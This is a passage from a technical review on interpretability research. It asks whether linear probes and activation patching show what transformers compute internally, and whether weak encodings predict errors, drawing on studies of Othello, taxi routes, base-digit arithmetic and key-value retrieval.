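*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* examines CODI, a method for training models to reason in a series of internal vectors instead of words. A teacher writes out every step, and a student learns to match the teacher's internal vector just before the answer. The student here is a three-layer transformer trained for a single task, so its size and training make it more like the models in the previous section than a pretrained one. The task is to compute

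s₁ = x₁

sₜ = (sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1) mod 50

For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate state s₂ is 13, and the answer s₃ is 66 mod 50, or 16. With three inputs, a linear probe can read s₂ at all six internal steps. With four inputs, it can read both intermediate states. With five or more, it can read only the last one or two, even when the calculation has 31 steps.

The model can skip the earlier states partly because the calculation loses information. If the next input is 10, the states 3 and 13 both lead to 31, so the difference between them no longer affects the result. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and merge states like this. A model that only has to give the final answer can rely on the last few inputs and a rough summary of the rest.

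With a prime modulus such as 41, no input merges states, so every early input continues to affect the answer. The model's accuracy then drops sharply, and even the last intermediate state becomes unreadable. A state can be unreadable because the model skips states it hardly needs, as with 50, or because it has largely failed to learn the task, as with 41. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which had no modular arithmetic and let the experimenters choose how many operations merge states.

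Much larger models can also give correct outputs without correct intermediate states, at least when asked for both. In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, about programs with nested loops and complex conditions. Without written reasoning, it scored 84.6% on final outputs, where a problem counted as solved only if the model was right on every version of the program. It answered only 19.0% of the questions about intermediate states correctly, compared with 64.9% when it used written reasoning. Many of these questions combine several conditions and may be harder than the question about the output. They also test what a model can report rather than what a probe could read.

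### What is weak at both sizes

A variable's value is hard to read except near the place where the program assigns it. In the small model of Wu and colleagues, the encoding was strong at the assignment but weak at the ends of lines. The boxes task gives a similar result in pretrained models, where the original contents are easy to read and the current contents are hard to read. But the two results may have different explanations. Wu and colleagues probed before the input showed which variable the model would have to report, so the model did not have to gather all the values in one vector. Ravulapalli and Chadha probed after the question, when the model should already have retrieved the value.

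Conditions that decide what the next action does may also be hard to read from a model. The small model that writes programs for a robot showed no clear sign of encoding whether an obstacle was ahead, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did not linearly encode whether the account was locked. But branching programs are among the easiest in Chen and colleagues' tests. Those programs mostly require comparing a given input with a number in the text, while the lockout requires a running count. The difficulty may therefore come from accumulating a quantity rather than branching on it. The low Resolved shares for arithmetic and loops are consistent with this.

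Model size doesn't explain the difficulty with accumulation. Li and colleagues trained models specifically to follow up to 100 rearrangements of objects. These models were mostly about a tenth the size of Qwen2.5-1.5B, yet a probe could read the current order from their later layers. A fair comparison between small and large models would therefore have to hold constant the training, the quantity probed, the position of the probe and the baseline, and no pair of these studies does that.

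Most of this work has no close equivalent of the program counter, because a model that predicts a program's output never has to predict which line runs next. The closest experiment is in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025), which measures outputs and doesn't use probes. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on records of program runs, had to predict the state several lines ahead. It still predicted control flow with 95.1% accuracy, but variables and return values became harder to predict the further ahead they were. In most programs, the next line to run is usually the following one, so the baseline for control flow is probably high, as it is for SUBLEQ. *CodeSense* (2025) asks models which branch a program takes, how often a loop runs and what value a variable has after a given iteration. The answers could also serve as labels for training probes, which would test for the program counter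 directly.

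## Does a weak readout mean that the model does not compute the quantity?

A transformer can rely on a quantity that a linear probe reads badly, so a weak readout does not mean that the model fails to compute it. A transformer can also ignore a quantity that a probe reads almost perfectly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both cases in a vision transformer that counts the objects in a picture. The network turns each patch of the picture into a token and gives its answer from one extra token, called CLS. It has 12 layers and counted up to ten objects without error.

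Huang and Chang used activation patching to find out which vectors affect a model's count of the objects in a picture. They took the middle-layer vector of one object from a picture with two objects and inserted it into a picture where that object was alone. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2. The object was the same in both pictures, so the vector must have carried something about the total. Yet a linear probe on the objects' vectors recovered the count poorly at those layers. In the final layers, the probe was right more than 90% of the time, but patching the objects no longer had any effect. A probe on the CLS token also passed 90% accuracy in the middle layers, well before the layers where patching that token could change the answer.

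The middle-layer result is harder to interpret than it looks, because the probe had to distinguish ten counts while the main patching test compared only two. A vector that separates one object from two, but not six from seven, would do badly on the probe test but well on the patching test. Further patches with three and four objects are consistent with this, since they often raised the answer but usually failed to restore the correct total.

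### Readable but not used

*Represented Is Not Computed* makes a stronger case that a model can encode a quantity without using it. In the base-digit task described earlier, with the position D counted from 0 on the right, the digit of N in base B is

⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For example, 437 in base 7 is 1163, and the digit at position 1 is 6. The formula gets there by dividing 437 by 7, rounding 62.43 down to 62, and taking the remainder after division by 7.

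Three ten-layer transformers, trained from different random starting weights, averaged 99.83% accuracy on test questions that paired numbers and bases that never occurred together in training. Linear probes recovered every stage of the formula.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Best R² | Where the probe did best | R² from N, B and D alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | 7 | 1.00 | Token for D, layer 0 | 0.25 |
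| N/Bᴰ | 62.43 | 0.96 | Token for D, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ | 62 | 0.96 | Token for D, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| Answer | 6 | 0.94 | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.33 |

The stages appear in the right order, which may suggest that the model works through the formula. Probes could recover much of this from untrained networks too, but training improved the readout. For Bᴰ, it closed 98% of the gap between the untrained network's R² and a perfect R² of 1.

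The decisive experiment changed what the output positions could read from the token for D. Attention reads a position through two vectors computed from its residual stream, a key and a value. The experiment replaced both vectors at every layer with those from a second question, the donor, which differed from the first in only one input and had a different answer. If the output positions read N/Bᴰ from this token, a donor with a different N should change the answer. In the example, a donor with N = 300 would supply a quotient of 42.86, and the answer would become 0.

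| Donor differs in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions therefore read only D from this token. D is the last input token in these tests, and information flows only from left to right, so no other input token could have passed the quotient on. The model encodes Bᴰ and N/Bᴰ almost perfectly at the D token, but as far as these tests can show, neither encoding affects the answer.

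Two further experiments are consistent with this. In the first, blocking the output positions from reading D at layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking layers 1 to 9 reduced it to 35%, so the useful reading happens in the early layers. The second searched for the attention connections that the model needs and kept about a fifth of the candidates. With only those connections, accuracy was still 93.4%, and N, B and D reached the output positions by mostly separate routes.

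*Represented Is Not Computed* suggests that when training improves an encoding the model never uses, the improvement may be a side effect. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so an operation that helps at the output positions may also produce related quantities at the token for D. The experiments did not break down the computation at the output positions, so the model may still calculate the quotient there.

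Othello provides a simpler example. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the full-sized Othello model as first updating its encoding of the board and then using it to predict legal moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe could read the board from a one-layer version, but editing that encoding did not affect the model's moves. Editing did affect the moves of a version with four layers and one attention head. A likely reason is that a one-layer model has no later layer in which to use the board.

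Addition may work the same way. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a forum post, reports near-perfect probes for digits and carries in a model with 599,296 parameters. But it also reports that only some of the mechanisms inferred from the probes held up when tested by patching on new examples, and it gives no figures for those tests.

### A probe for the wrong variable

The Othello model also shows the opposite mismatch, since it uses the board state even though linear probes for black, white and empty squares read it poorly. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the first study of the model, these probes had an error rate of 20.4%, compared with 1.7% for a non-linear probe with one hidden layer. The study then edited the model's vectors until the non-linear probe's output was a different board, and the model made moves that were legal on the new board.

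Othello-GPT encodes whether a stone belongs to the player about to move. The stone's colour is therefore an exclusive-or of its owner (mine or theirs) and whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't read. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* found the right variable by looking at individual neurons. One responded to white on one square and black on another at odd moves, and to the reverse at even moves. A linear probe trained only on odd or only on even moves was nearly perfect on those moves, and worked reasonably well on the others once its output was flipped. Reversing the sign of the coordinate along a square's mine-or-theirs direction after layer 4 made the model play as if the stone belonged to the other player. The post calls this intervention the weakest part of the work, because it covers only a few cases and needed some tuning. The follow-up paper,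 *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), reports that the same kind of vector arithmetic controls the model accurately.

In a forum study of Sudoku, the individual cell was the wrong variable to probe. The study trained an eight-layer transformer to write out solutions one placement at a time, and the model filled in 97.5% of grids correctly. Probes for the digit in each filled cell had an average AUC of 0.983, which is high but surprisingly imperfect for information that the model had just read. Probes had an AUC of 1.0 for whether each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contained a given digit, and for whether a digit was still allowed in an empty cell.

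One would expect this pattern if the model encodes only which digits each row, column and box contains. An 8 is allowed in an empty cell if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box. A linear probe can detect this without error by adding three numbers, one each for the row, column and box, that are 1 if the 8 is present and 0 if it isn't. The sum is zero exactly when the 8 is allowed. But if a filled cell's row, column and box all contain an 8, the 8 may be in that cell or there may be several 8s elsewhere, so a probe can't reliably determine the cell's content from this encoding. The model also uses this encoding. In a puzzle where a cell had to be an 8, subtracting the direction for "8 in this row" caused the model to rank other digits above 8 for that cell.

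The robot's direction in Jin and Rinard's model, which only a non-linear probe read well, could be a similar case. If the model encodes the starting direction and the net number of quarter turns separately, the current direction is their sum modulo 4. A linear probe can't read that sum for the same reason it can't read an exclusive-or. Probing for the net turn would be a simple way to test this.

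### Circular codes

Numbers can also be hard to read because their encoding is curved, like the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier. Suppose a model places the digits 0 to 9 evenly around a circle, so that the digit n has the coordinates

x = cos(2πn/10), y = sin(2πn/10)

Two linear probes can give opposite results on the same encoding. If a model encodes a digit n as the point (cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10)), the best linear regression for n has an R² of 0.63 and a typical error of 1.7, which is too large for arithmetic. But a probe with a separate direction for each digit is always right. When the direction for the digit m is (cos(2πm/10), sin(2πm/10)), its score is cos(2π(n − m)/10), which is largest when m equals n.

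Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found that this matters in practice. They studied language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters that have a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. Each integer has only one embedding, so an ordinary classifier can't learn a direction for a number left out of its training data. They therefore built the directions for all numbers from a shared set of sine waves. Their probe identified unseen numbers almost perfectly in nearly all the models and consistently beat a regression along a single direction. It scored zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, so the waves alone don't explain its accuracy.

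The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings do not follow the wave pattern. The probe did badly on this model, although the model got 99.95% of additions and 99.63% of subtractions right. The model must encode the numbers in some form that the probe misses.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to every layer of six models and to numbers in ordinary text. Probe accuracy was above 80% in all but two cases and above 90% in most. Accuracy also depended on the probe's training examples. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts generalised poorly to ordinary text.

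These are numbers the model has just read, at the position where it read them. An operand value that attention fetches from another cell could be encoded differently. Even so, a researcher who finds a low R² for mem[a] should try fitting one direction per value before calling the encoding weak.

### Simple quantities take up more room

Training may also give some quantities much more of the residual stream than others that matter just as much. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two features of a 32-bit input. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly and needed each for exactly one output. But a follow-up, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues' *Representation biases*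 (2025), reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one for only about 5%.

Two causes explain most of the difference. Networks learn the easy feature first, and training them on the hard feature first reduced the difference. A network can also compute a non-linear feature in several ways, which leave different intermediate results in the vectors, so the feature's variance is spread over more directions.

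Lampinen and colleagues checked that the networks use both the easy and the hard feature. Moving a vector far enough along the hard feature's direction flipped the output for that feature in every test example and left the easy feature's output unchanged. This took a smaller shift than flipping the easy feature's output, because the hard feature's two values are closer together.

A feature can be linearly readable even if it explains only a small share of the variance. Here, the output layer is itself a linear readout and gets the hard feature right every time. The share measures how well the feature predicts the vector, whereas a probe predicts the feature from the vector. But a feature with a small share is easier to miss, especially with a penalised probe.

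Suppose each feature has a direction of its own, with a variance of 0.5 for the easy feature and 0.05 for the hard one, and that λ/n is 0.05. By the ridge formula given earlier, the probe's prediction is the true value multiplied by

variance / (variance + λ/n)

This is 0.91 for the easy feature and 0.5 for the hard one, so their R² values are 0.99 and 0.75, even though the vector contains both without any noise. Keeping only the vectors' directions of greatest variance can lose more of the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept the top two directions, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one, and it stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

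The bias also occurs in transformers. Features that the model outputs earlier tend to take up more variance in its last layers, and in the small networks rare features took up less variance than common ones. Exceptions include some image models that favour shape over colour even though they learn colour first, and small networks that favour the hard feature under one combination of training settings. In one set of transformer experiments, a feature's share of the variance was not strongly correlated with how accurately the model computed it.

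All this suggests that in a SUBLEQ model, the branch outcome may take up much less of the residual stream than a copied memory value, because the outcome depends non-linearly on the state and "taken" may be the rarer case. If so, a modest gap between the probes for the two would be weak evidence of how well the model computes either.

*Representation biases* also discusses an extreme possibility, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The system computes the right result, but its internal values look meaningless to anyone without the key. This proves that a computation can be hidden from every simple readout, but it is not evidence that training produces anything similar.

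Finally, the model may have no stored value to read. The variable and arithmetic models discussed earlier keep values at other positions or merge states that lead to the same answer. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) found that in counting tasks, recurrent networks update a running count, whereas two-layer transformers recompute it from the tokens at every step.

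### Does a model encode only what it needs?

A forum study from June 2026 proposed that the residual stream contains a feature if and only if predicting the next token requires it. The author tested this rule on small transformers and published two sets of predictions before training the models they covered. Both sets included features that, according to the rule, the model should not encode. Such a prediction failed if a probe on the trained model outperformed the same probe on an untrained network by more than 10 percentage points.

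The first model learned to write out paths through 64-cell mazes. To predict the next step, it needs the current cell and the goal, but not the starting cell. A probe still recovered the starting cell with 20% accuracy, compared with 5% for the untrained network. The author then weakened the rule to allow for attention carrying input tokens forward even when the model doesn't need them.

The second model learned from records of requests to a web server. The weaker rule correctly predicted that the model would encode the size of the first response in a session, and the probe beat the untrained network by 17 points on this quantity. But the rule wrongly predicted that the model would not encode the number of large responses so far in the session, because no single token gives that number. The probe beat the untrained network by 29 points on this count, and by 22 after the author controlled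 for position in the session.

These failures are evidence against the rule, but not conclusive evidence. The author had to judge what a model needs and may have been wrong. For example, if large responses tend to come in bursts, the running count helps to predict the next one. The probes were also non-linear, and their 20% accuracy for the starting cell is well above the baseline but falls far short of showing a clear encoding. At the least, the study shows that it is difficult to infer what a model encodes from a description of its task. SUBLEQ requires a branch outcome, but a trained model may not encode it, and even if a probe finds it, the model may not need it.

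### What a probe score supports

A high score alone is evidence that a simple readout can recover the quantity from these vectors better than the baselines do. A low score is evidence only that this type of probe, with these labels and training examples, does not recover it at the places tested. Changing the same vector and observing the output provides evidence about whether the model uses the quantity.

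| Linear probe | Output when the vector changes | Reasonable conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Changes as predicted | The model uses the vector, probably for this quantity | Othello board as "mine" and "yours" |
| Accurate | Stays the same | The quantity is available there, but the model does not use it from there | N/Bᴰ at the token for D |
| Inaccurate | Changes as predicted | The model uses something related, in a form that the probe misses | Othello board as black and white |
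| Inaccurate | Stays the same | No sign of the quantity there, though it may be elsewhere | CLS token in the early layers of the counting model |

The same asymmetry exists in brain research. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) proves that a signal can help to predict a response without causing it, and that a cause may add nothing to the prediction. In SUBLEQ, for example, the difference between the operands causes the branch outcome, which determines the next program counter. Once a probe has the branch outcome, adding the difference cannot improve its prediction of whether the machine will jump.

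Patching results can be ambiguous too. Replacing a whole vector shows that something in it matters, but not which quantity. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) illustrates this problem in a language model's written reasoning. Replacing the complete internal state strongly controlled which candidate answer the model mentioned next. An attempt to change only what the probe reads failed a check on the method itself, and the paper draws no conclusion from it. A patch that has no effect can also mislead, because later layers may compensate for it. In the Othello model, there were signs that the final MLP did this.

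Well-chosen donors can narrow down which quantity a vector carries, as in the base-digit experiment. In the SUBLEQ example, the machine jumps and the next program counter is 6. One donor could have the same addresses but operands that do not cause a jump, and another could jump to address c = 9. If a vector carries only the branch outcome, patching it from the first donor should change the next program counter to 3, and patching it from the second should leave the counter at 6. If the vector carries the selected address, the results should be 3 and 9. This test would work even if a linear probe could not read the branch outcome at all.

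## Do weak encodings predict where a model fails?

The idea that weak encodings predict errors combines three claims, and each could be true without the others.

- **Between quantities:** the quantities a model encodes weakly cause more of its errors. If a SUBLEQ model encodes the branch outcome worse than the operand values, most of its wrong steps should be wrong jumps.
- **Between inputs:** the model fails more often on the inputs where it encodes a given quantity weakly. Its wrong jumps should occur on the steps where a probe can't recover the branch outcome.
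- **Between models:** models with weaker encodings make more errors, and so do earlier checkpoints (snapshots of one model during training).

Only the claim about inputs would let someone identify a particular answer as doubtful.

### A two-by-two test

To test the claim about inputs, researchers have to compare the probe with the model on the same inputs. In an invented example, a model executes 1,000 SUBLEQ steps while a linear probe reads mem[a] from the model's vectors.

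| | Model right | Model wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 772 | 88 | 10% |
| Probe wrong | 88 | 52 | 37% |

The model makes errors almost four times as often when the probe is wrong as when it is right. But suppose 800 of the steps are easy and 200 are hard, perhaps because the hard ones involve large numbers.

| | Both right | Only the model wrong | Only the probe wrong | Both wrong |
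|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy steps | 722 | 38 | 38 | 2 |
| Hard steps | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

On easy steps, the model errs 5% of the time whether the probe is right (38 of 760) or wrong (2 of 40). On hard steps, it errs 50% of the time in both cases (50 of 100 each). Within each group, the model's error rate doesn't depend on whether the probe is right, so the difference in difficulty explains the whole link between probe errors and model errors. The probe is also right on 88 of the model's 140 errors, so weak encodings couldn't account for most of the errors even if the link were causal.

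Comparing inputs of equal difficulty solves this problem only if the researcher knows what makes an input difficult. Changing the encoding while keeping the input the same is a better test.

Weak encodings and errors may occur together simply because a task is difficult. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits the accuracy of three large language models with a formula based on the length of the task. The formula fits all three well on a task where the model starts with a number C and repeatedly replaces it with A · C + B, taking new values of A and B from two lists each time. The paper suggests that the errors come from noise accumulating in attention. Such noise could corrupt both a probe's readout and the model's answer, even if the answer didn't depend on the quantity the probe reads.

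### A taxi model that loses its place

The most detailed evidence for a link comes from transformers that predict taxi routes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained them on rides through Manhattan, each written as tokens for the origin, the destination and then the moves, such as "N" or "SW". The best model, trained on random walks, made legal moves 99% of the time. But the street map implied by its outputs contained many streets that don't exist, and Vafa and colleagues concluded that it had not learned a coherent map.

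Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model's internal vectors and reached a different conclusion. They found that the model has a nearly correct map but sometimes loses track of where the taxi is on it. The taxi's current intersection resembles a program counter because it determines which moves are legal, changes with every move, and doesn't appear in the sequence once the ride is under way, so the model has to keep track of it.

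Beckmann and colleagues averaged the model's vectors over many visits to each intersection. They then identified the current intersection as the one whose average was closest to the current vector. This method is also a linear classifier. At layer 18 of 48, it was right 99.7% of the time on unseen rides, compared with 98.1% for an ordinary linear probe.

The model also uses this encoding. Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the direction that encodes the taxi's intersection from the activations at layer 11 and added the direction that encodes another intersection. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model then chose the move that would reach the goal from the new intersection. It never did so without the edit, but it did so in 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections.

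### How one intersection interferes with another

The model has directions for 4,516 intersections, but 90% of their variance lies in 244 dimensions of the residual stream. The directions therefore overlap, with an average angle of 48° between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour. This is called superposition, where a model stores more features than it has dimensions. It causes interference, because a vector that points towards one intersection also points partly towards its neighbours.

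Let s be the strength of the correct intersection in the vector, which Beckmann and colleagues call the write, and let θ be the angle between the correct direction and a wrong one. The correct intersection scores s. The wrong one scores s · cos θ + e, where e is the contribution from everything else in the vector. The wrong intersection wins if

e > s · (1 − cos θ)

If s is 360 and cos θ is 0.65, this takes an e of 126. If s falls to 244, an e of 85 is enough. Noise along a typical direction is around 50 to 60, but there are thousands of wrong intersections, so some will receive much more.

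Many of these mix-ups are harmless. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, and for 61% of intersections, the one with the most similar direction allows exactly the same moves. If the model confuses two such intersections, its next move is still legal. It can then recover its place because it also reads the positions it encoded at earlier moves. These cases belong in the "probe wrong, model right" cell of the two-by-two table.

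### Tracing the illegal moves

Vafa and colleagues tested the model on pairs of places a median of 32 moves apart, while its training rides started about 9 moves from the goal. On these longer rides, it reached the goal for 81% of pairs and made an illegal move in 8.5% of rides. Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal moves by the state of the vector just before each one. The last column of the table shows by what fraction the probability of an illegal move fell when they removed the noise from the part of the vector that encodes position.

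| Failure | Share of illegal moves | Highest-scoring intersection | Median write | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | Wrong, with a similar direction | 244 | 80% |
| Full corruption | 29% | Wrong, with an unrelated direction | 171 | 63% |
| Silent slip | 24% | Correct | Not given | 90% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | Either | 296 | 74% |

In a give-up slip, a signal to stop the ride is active as well, and the position is unusually noisy. Most of the remaining illegal moves occurred because the model picks its moves at random according to their probabilities, and occasionally picks one with a probability close to zero.

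These figures strongly support the claim about inputs. A wrong intersection has the highest score at about 1.5% of all steps in such rides, but just before at least 53% of the illegal moves. An illegal move is therefore about 70 times as likely when the readout is wrong as when it is right. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different samples of rides.

In a silent slip, the correct intersection has the highest probe score, but several wrong intersections are also active, and together they make an illegal move more likely. The probe counts as right even though the encoding causes the error. Recording the correct intersection's margin over the runners-up would be more informative than recording only whether the probe is right.

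Difficulty could plausibly explain both the weak writes and the errors. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the goal make up 5.4% of the steps in the harder rides but account for 57.4% of the illegal moves. The write is also weakest in these states, which make up only 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides. Replacing the destination with a more distant one, while keeping every move the same, weakened the write in 87% of cases.

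The difficulty of a ride can't be the whole explanation, because changing the vector while keeping the ride the same also changed the model's errors. Restoring the write to a normal level removed 56% of the probability the model gave to illegal moves in fatal slips and 75% in full corruption. Weakening the write and adding noise made the model choose illegal moves in states where it had located the taxi correctly.

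Beckmann and colleagues ran a more specific test on 400 states late in rides that were going well. They added the direction of a wrong intersection at three strengths, which made the model's preferred move illegal in 18%, 42% and 48% of cases. Every one of these moves would have been legal at the wrong intersection. Adding a random direction made the preferred move illegal in at most 12% of cases. The errors therefore depend on which intersection the model confuses with the correct one.

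In a final experiment, Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's direction after every move. This edit reduced the share of rides with an illegal move from 8.5% to 2.7%, preventing about two-thirds of the failures. In a second test, which forces the taxi to take detours, it raised the share of rides that reached the goal from 63.1% to 71.9%.

A correct readout at one moment is weak evidence about errors much later. Another of Vafa and colleagues' tests compares two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. In a sample of 146 pairs, the readout was correct at the end of both routes every time, but 94 pairs failed the test. The model stopped tracking its position correctly during the continuations, some of which were very long. For a program, this means a correct readout at step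 5 can't rule out an error at step 50.

### Comparing models

The taxi experiments also provide evidence on the claim about models. Beckmann and colleagues compared five models that differ in training data, size and training objective. The table counts an intersection as readable if the readout is right at least 90% of the time.

| Training data and model | Readable intersections | Steps with a wrong readout, harder rides | Harder rides without an illegal move | Detours completed |
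|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | Not given | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | Not given | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large model | 99.6% | 1.52% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small model | 99.7% | 0.56% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small model, extra objective | 99.9% | 0.24% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The two models that encode intersections badly also perform much worse, as the claim predicts. Among the three random-walk models, the readout on ordinary rides is close to perfect and can't explain the differences in performance, but the share of wrong readouts on the harder rides ranks the models correctly by performance. Researchers should therefore measure encoding strength under the conditions in which the model fails. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, though, and their training differed, with six passes through the data for the small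 ones and one for the large one.

Checkpoints of one small model provide some evidence for the claim about quantities. After 10,000 training steps, its intersection directions gave the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections, but only 71.1% of intersections were readable, and only 48.5% of the harder rides were free of illegal moves. By the end of training, the legal-move figure was about the same, but 99.6% of intersections were readable and 95.0% of the harder rides were free of illegal moves. Performance improved along with the quantity that had been weakly encoded. However, this is a single training run, and other abilities may have improved too.

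Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) tested the claim about models on a simpler quantity in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* They trained 25 transformers on series of number pairs with y = wx, where the slope w is constant within a series. The model receives several pairs and a new x, and has to output the matching y. The slope is an intermediate value that appears in neither the input nor the output.

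The smallest of these models had one layer and vectors with two coordinates, and the largest had five layers and 32 coordinates. Small models often didn't encode w at all, even when the probe also tested for w², while larger ones usually encoded it linearly. Models with better encodings generally made smaller errors. In the best models, the encoding and the predictions also improved together as the series got longer. The series contain no noise, so one pair with a non-zero x is enough to determine w. The longer series therefore helped the model extract information that one such pair already contained.

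Size is a confounder, since larger models could have better encodings and smaller errors for unrelated reasons. A model might also not need the slope w, because it could calculate x₂/x₁ and multiply the result by y₁ to get the correct y₂. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore edited the models' vectors to make the outputs follow a slope of 0.5. This worked fully in 4 models and partly in 5, and failed in the other 16. So for most of these models, there is a correlation but no direct evidence that the encoded slope determines the output.

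### The right value, but the wrong answer

In the taxi model, most illegal moves occurred when the encoding of the position was corrupted. But in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could often recover the correct value even when the model gave a wrong one. They call such errors procedural hallucinations, in which the prompt contains everything needed to find the answer by a clear rule, but the model doesn't follow the rule.

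In one task, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with long filler text after each, and the model must output the value of KEY1. In the other, the prompt assigns three values to the same key in turn, and the model must output the first. This is similar to asking a SUBLEQ model for the old content of an overwritten cell. There are about 50 possible values, each a single token. To make the tasks harder, the filler repeats a wrong value 12 times.

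Karim and colleagues assume that the model first encodes the correct value (stage 1) and then has to output it (stage 2). They divide errors at the second stage into two types. In a stage 2A error, the model's preferred token isn't one of the possible values at all, but perhaps a punctuation mark. In a stage 2B error, the model gives one of the possible values, but the wrong one. Two differences between the model's output scores separate the types:

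gate gap = highest score of a possible value − highest score of any other token

value gap = score of the correct value − highest score of a wrong value

Suppose "banana" scores 9, "apple" 7 and a comma 6. The gate gap is 3, so the model answers with one of the possible values. The value gap is −2, so it picks the wrong one. This is a stage 2B error. If the comma scored 10, the gate gap would be −1 and this would be a stage 2A error.

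The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B. The probe reads the final layer's vector at the position where the model answers. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Share of errors in stage 2B | Probe's accuracy on stage 2B errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 64.1% | 73.9% |
| First of two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 96.8% | 39.0% |
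| First value of one key | 256 | 6.9% | 75.4% | 35.4% |
| First value of one key | 512 | 0.0% | 99.4% | 12.4% |

With two keys and 256 filler tokens, the probe recovers the correct value in almost three-quarters of the stage 2B errors. The output matrix is also a linear readout, but its directions were fixed when the model was trained, while the probe's directions were fitted to the correct labels. The final vector can therefore encode the correct value in a form that the probe detects but that has little effect on the output scores, or a competing value can score higher. A better encoding of the correct value might not be enough to fix these errors.

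This contradicts the simplest version of the claim about inputs, that the model fails because the value is unreadable. The claim itself could still hold if the probe misreads the value more often when the model is wrong than when it is right. For example, if the probe recovered the value in 95% of the trials the model gets right, a wrong readout would still be a warning sign.

The value is also much less readable in the other three conditions, so "present but not used" describes only a minority of the errors there. Some of this drop may be due to the probe, which was trained on half of the 800 trials, or only about eight examples for each of the 50 values.

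### How much information does the output use?

Karim and colleagues describe the difference between the probe and the model in terms of information. The available information is how much information the final vector contains about the correct value, and the used information is how much the model's choice contains about it. The used information can't exceed the available information because the choice is a function of the vector. They call the ratio of used to available information routing efficiency.

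A classical result, Fano's inequality, connects information with error rates. If M values are equally common and the model picks the wrong one with probability ε, then

used information ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε · ln(M − 1)

where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) measures the uncertainty about whether the choice is wrong. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. With 50 values, a perfect model would use ln 50 = 3.91 nats. In the easiest condition, the correct value has the highest score among the possible values in 25.5% of trials, so ε is 0.745 and the bound is 3.91 − 0.57 − 2.90 = 0.44 nats. The same formula gives 2.32 nats for a probe with 73.9% accuracy.

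The comparison has two weaknesses. The formula assumes that all values are equally common, which may not hold among the errors, so Karim and colleagues treat the 2.32 nats as a rough indication rather than a bound. The more basic weakness is that the inequality gives only a minimum for the used information, so a low result doesn't show that the model uses little. A model that always named the next word in the list of values would be wrong every time, but the correct answer could be worked out exactly from its output, so the used information would be 3.91 nats. The probe's accuracy on the errors is simpler and more convincing evidence.

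Karim and colleagues also used activation patching to locate the failure. They took a run with the misleading filler and replaced some of its activations with those from a run with random filler. Replacing the output of late attention layers often moved the model towards the correct value. Replacing the last MLP's output moved Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Gemma 2 2B away from it. Karim and colleagues conclude that late MLPs corrupt the answer, but this doesn't follow. If the last MLP had caused the error, replacing its output with one from a run without the misleading filler should have helped, as it did in Llama 3.2 3B.

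### Predicting errors from the model's algorithm

Researchers can sometimes predict a model's failures without measuring any encoding, by working out the method the model has learned and looking for inputs on which that method goes wrong. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) did this in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* with a small transformer that adds one to a binary number. They reconstructed its method by changing digits and position information while the model wrote its answer and observing how it continued.

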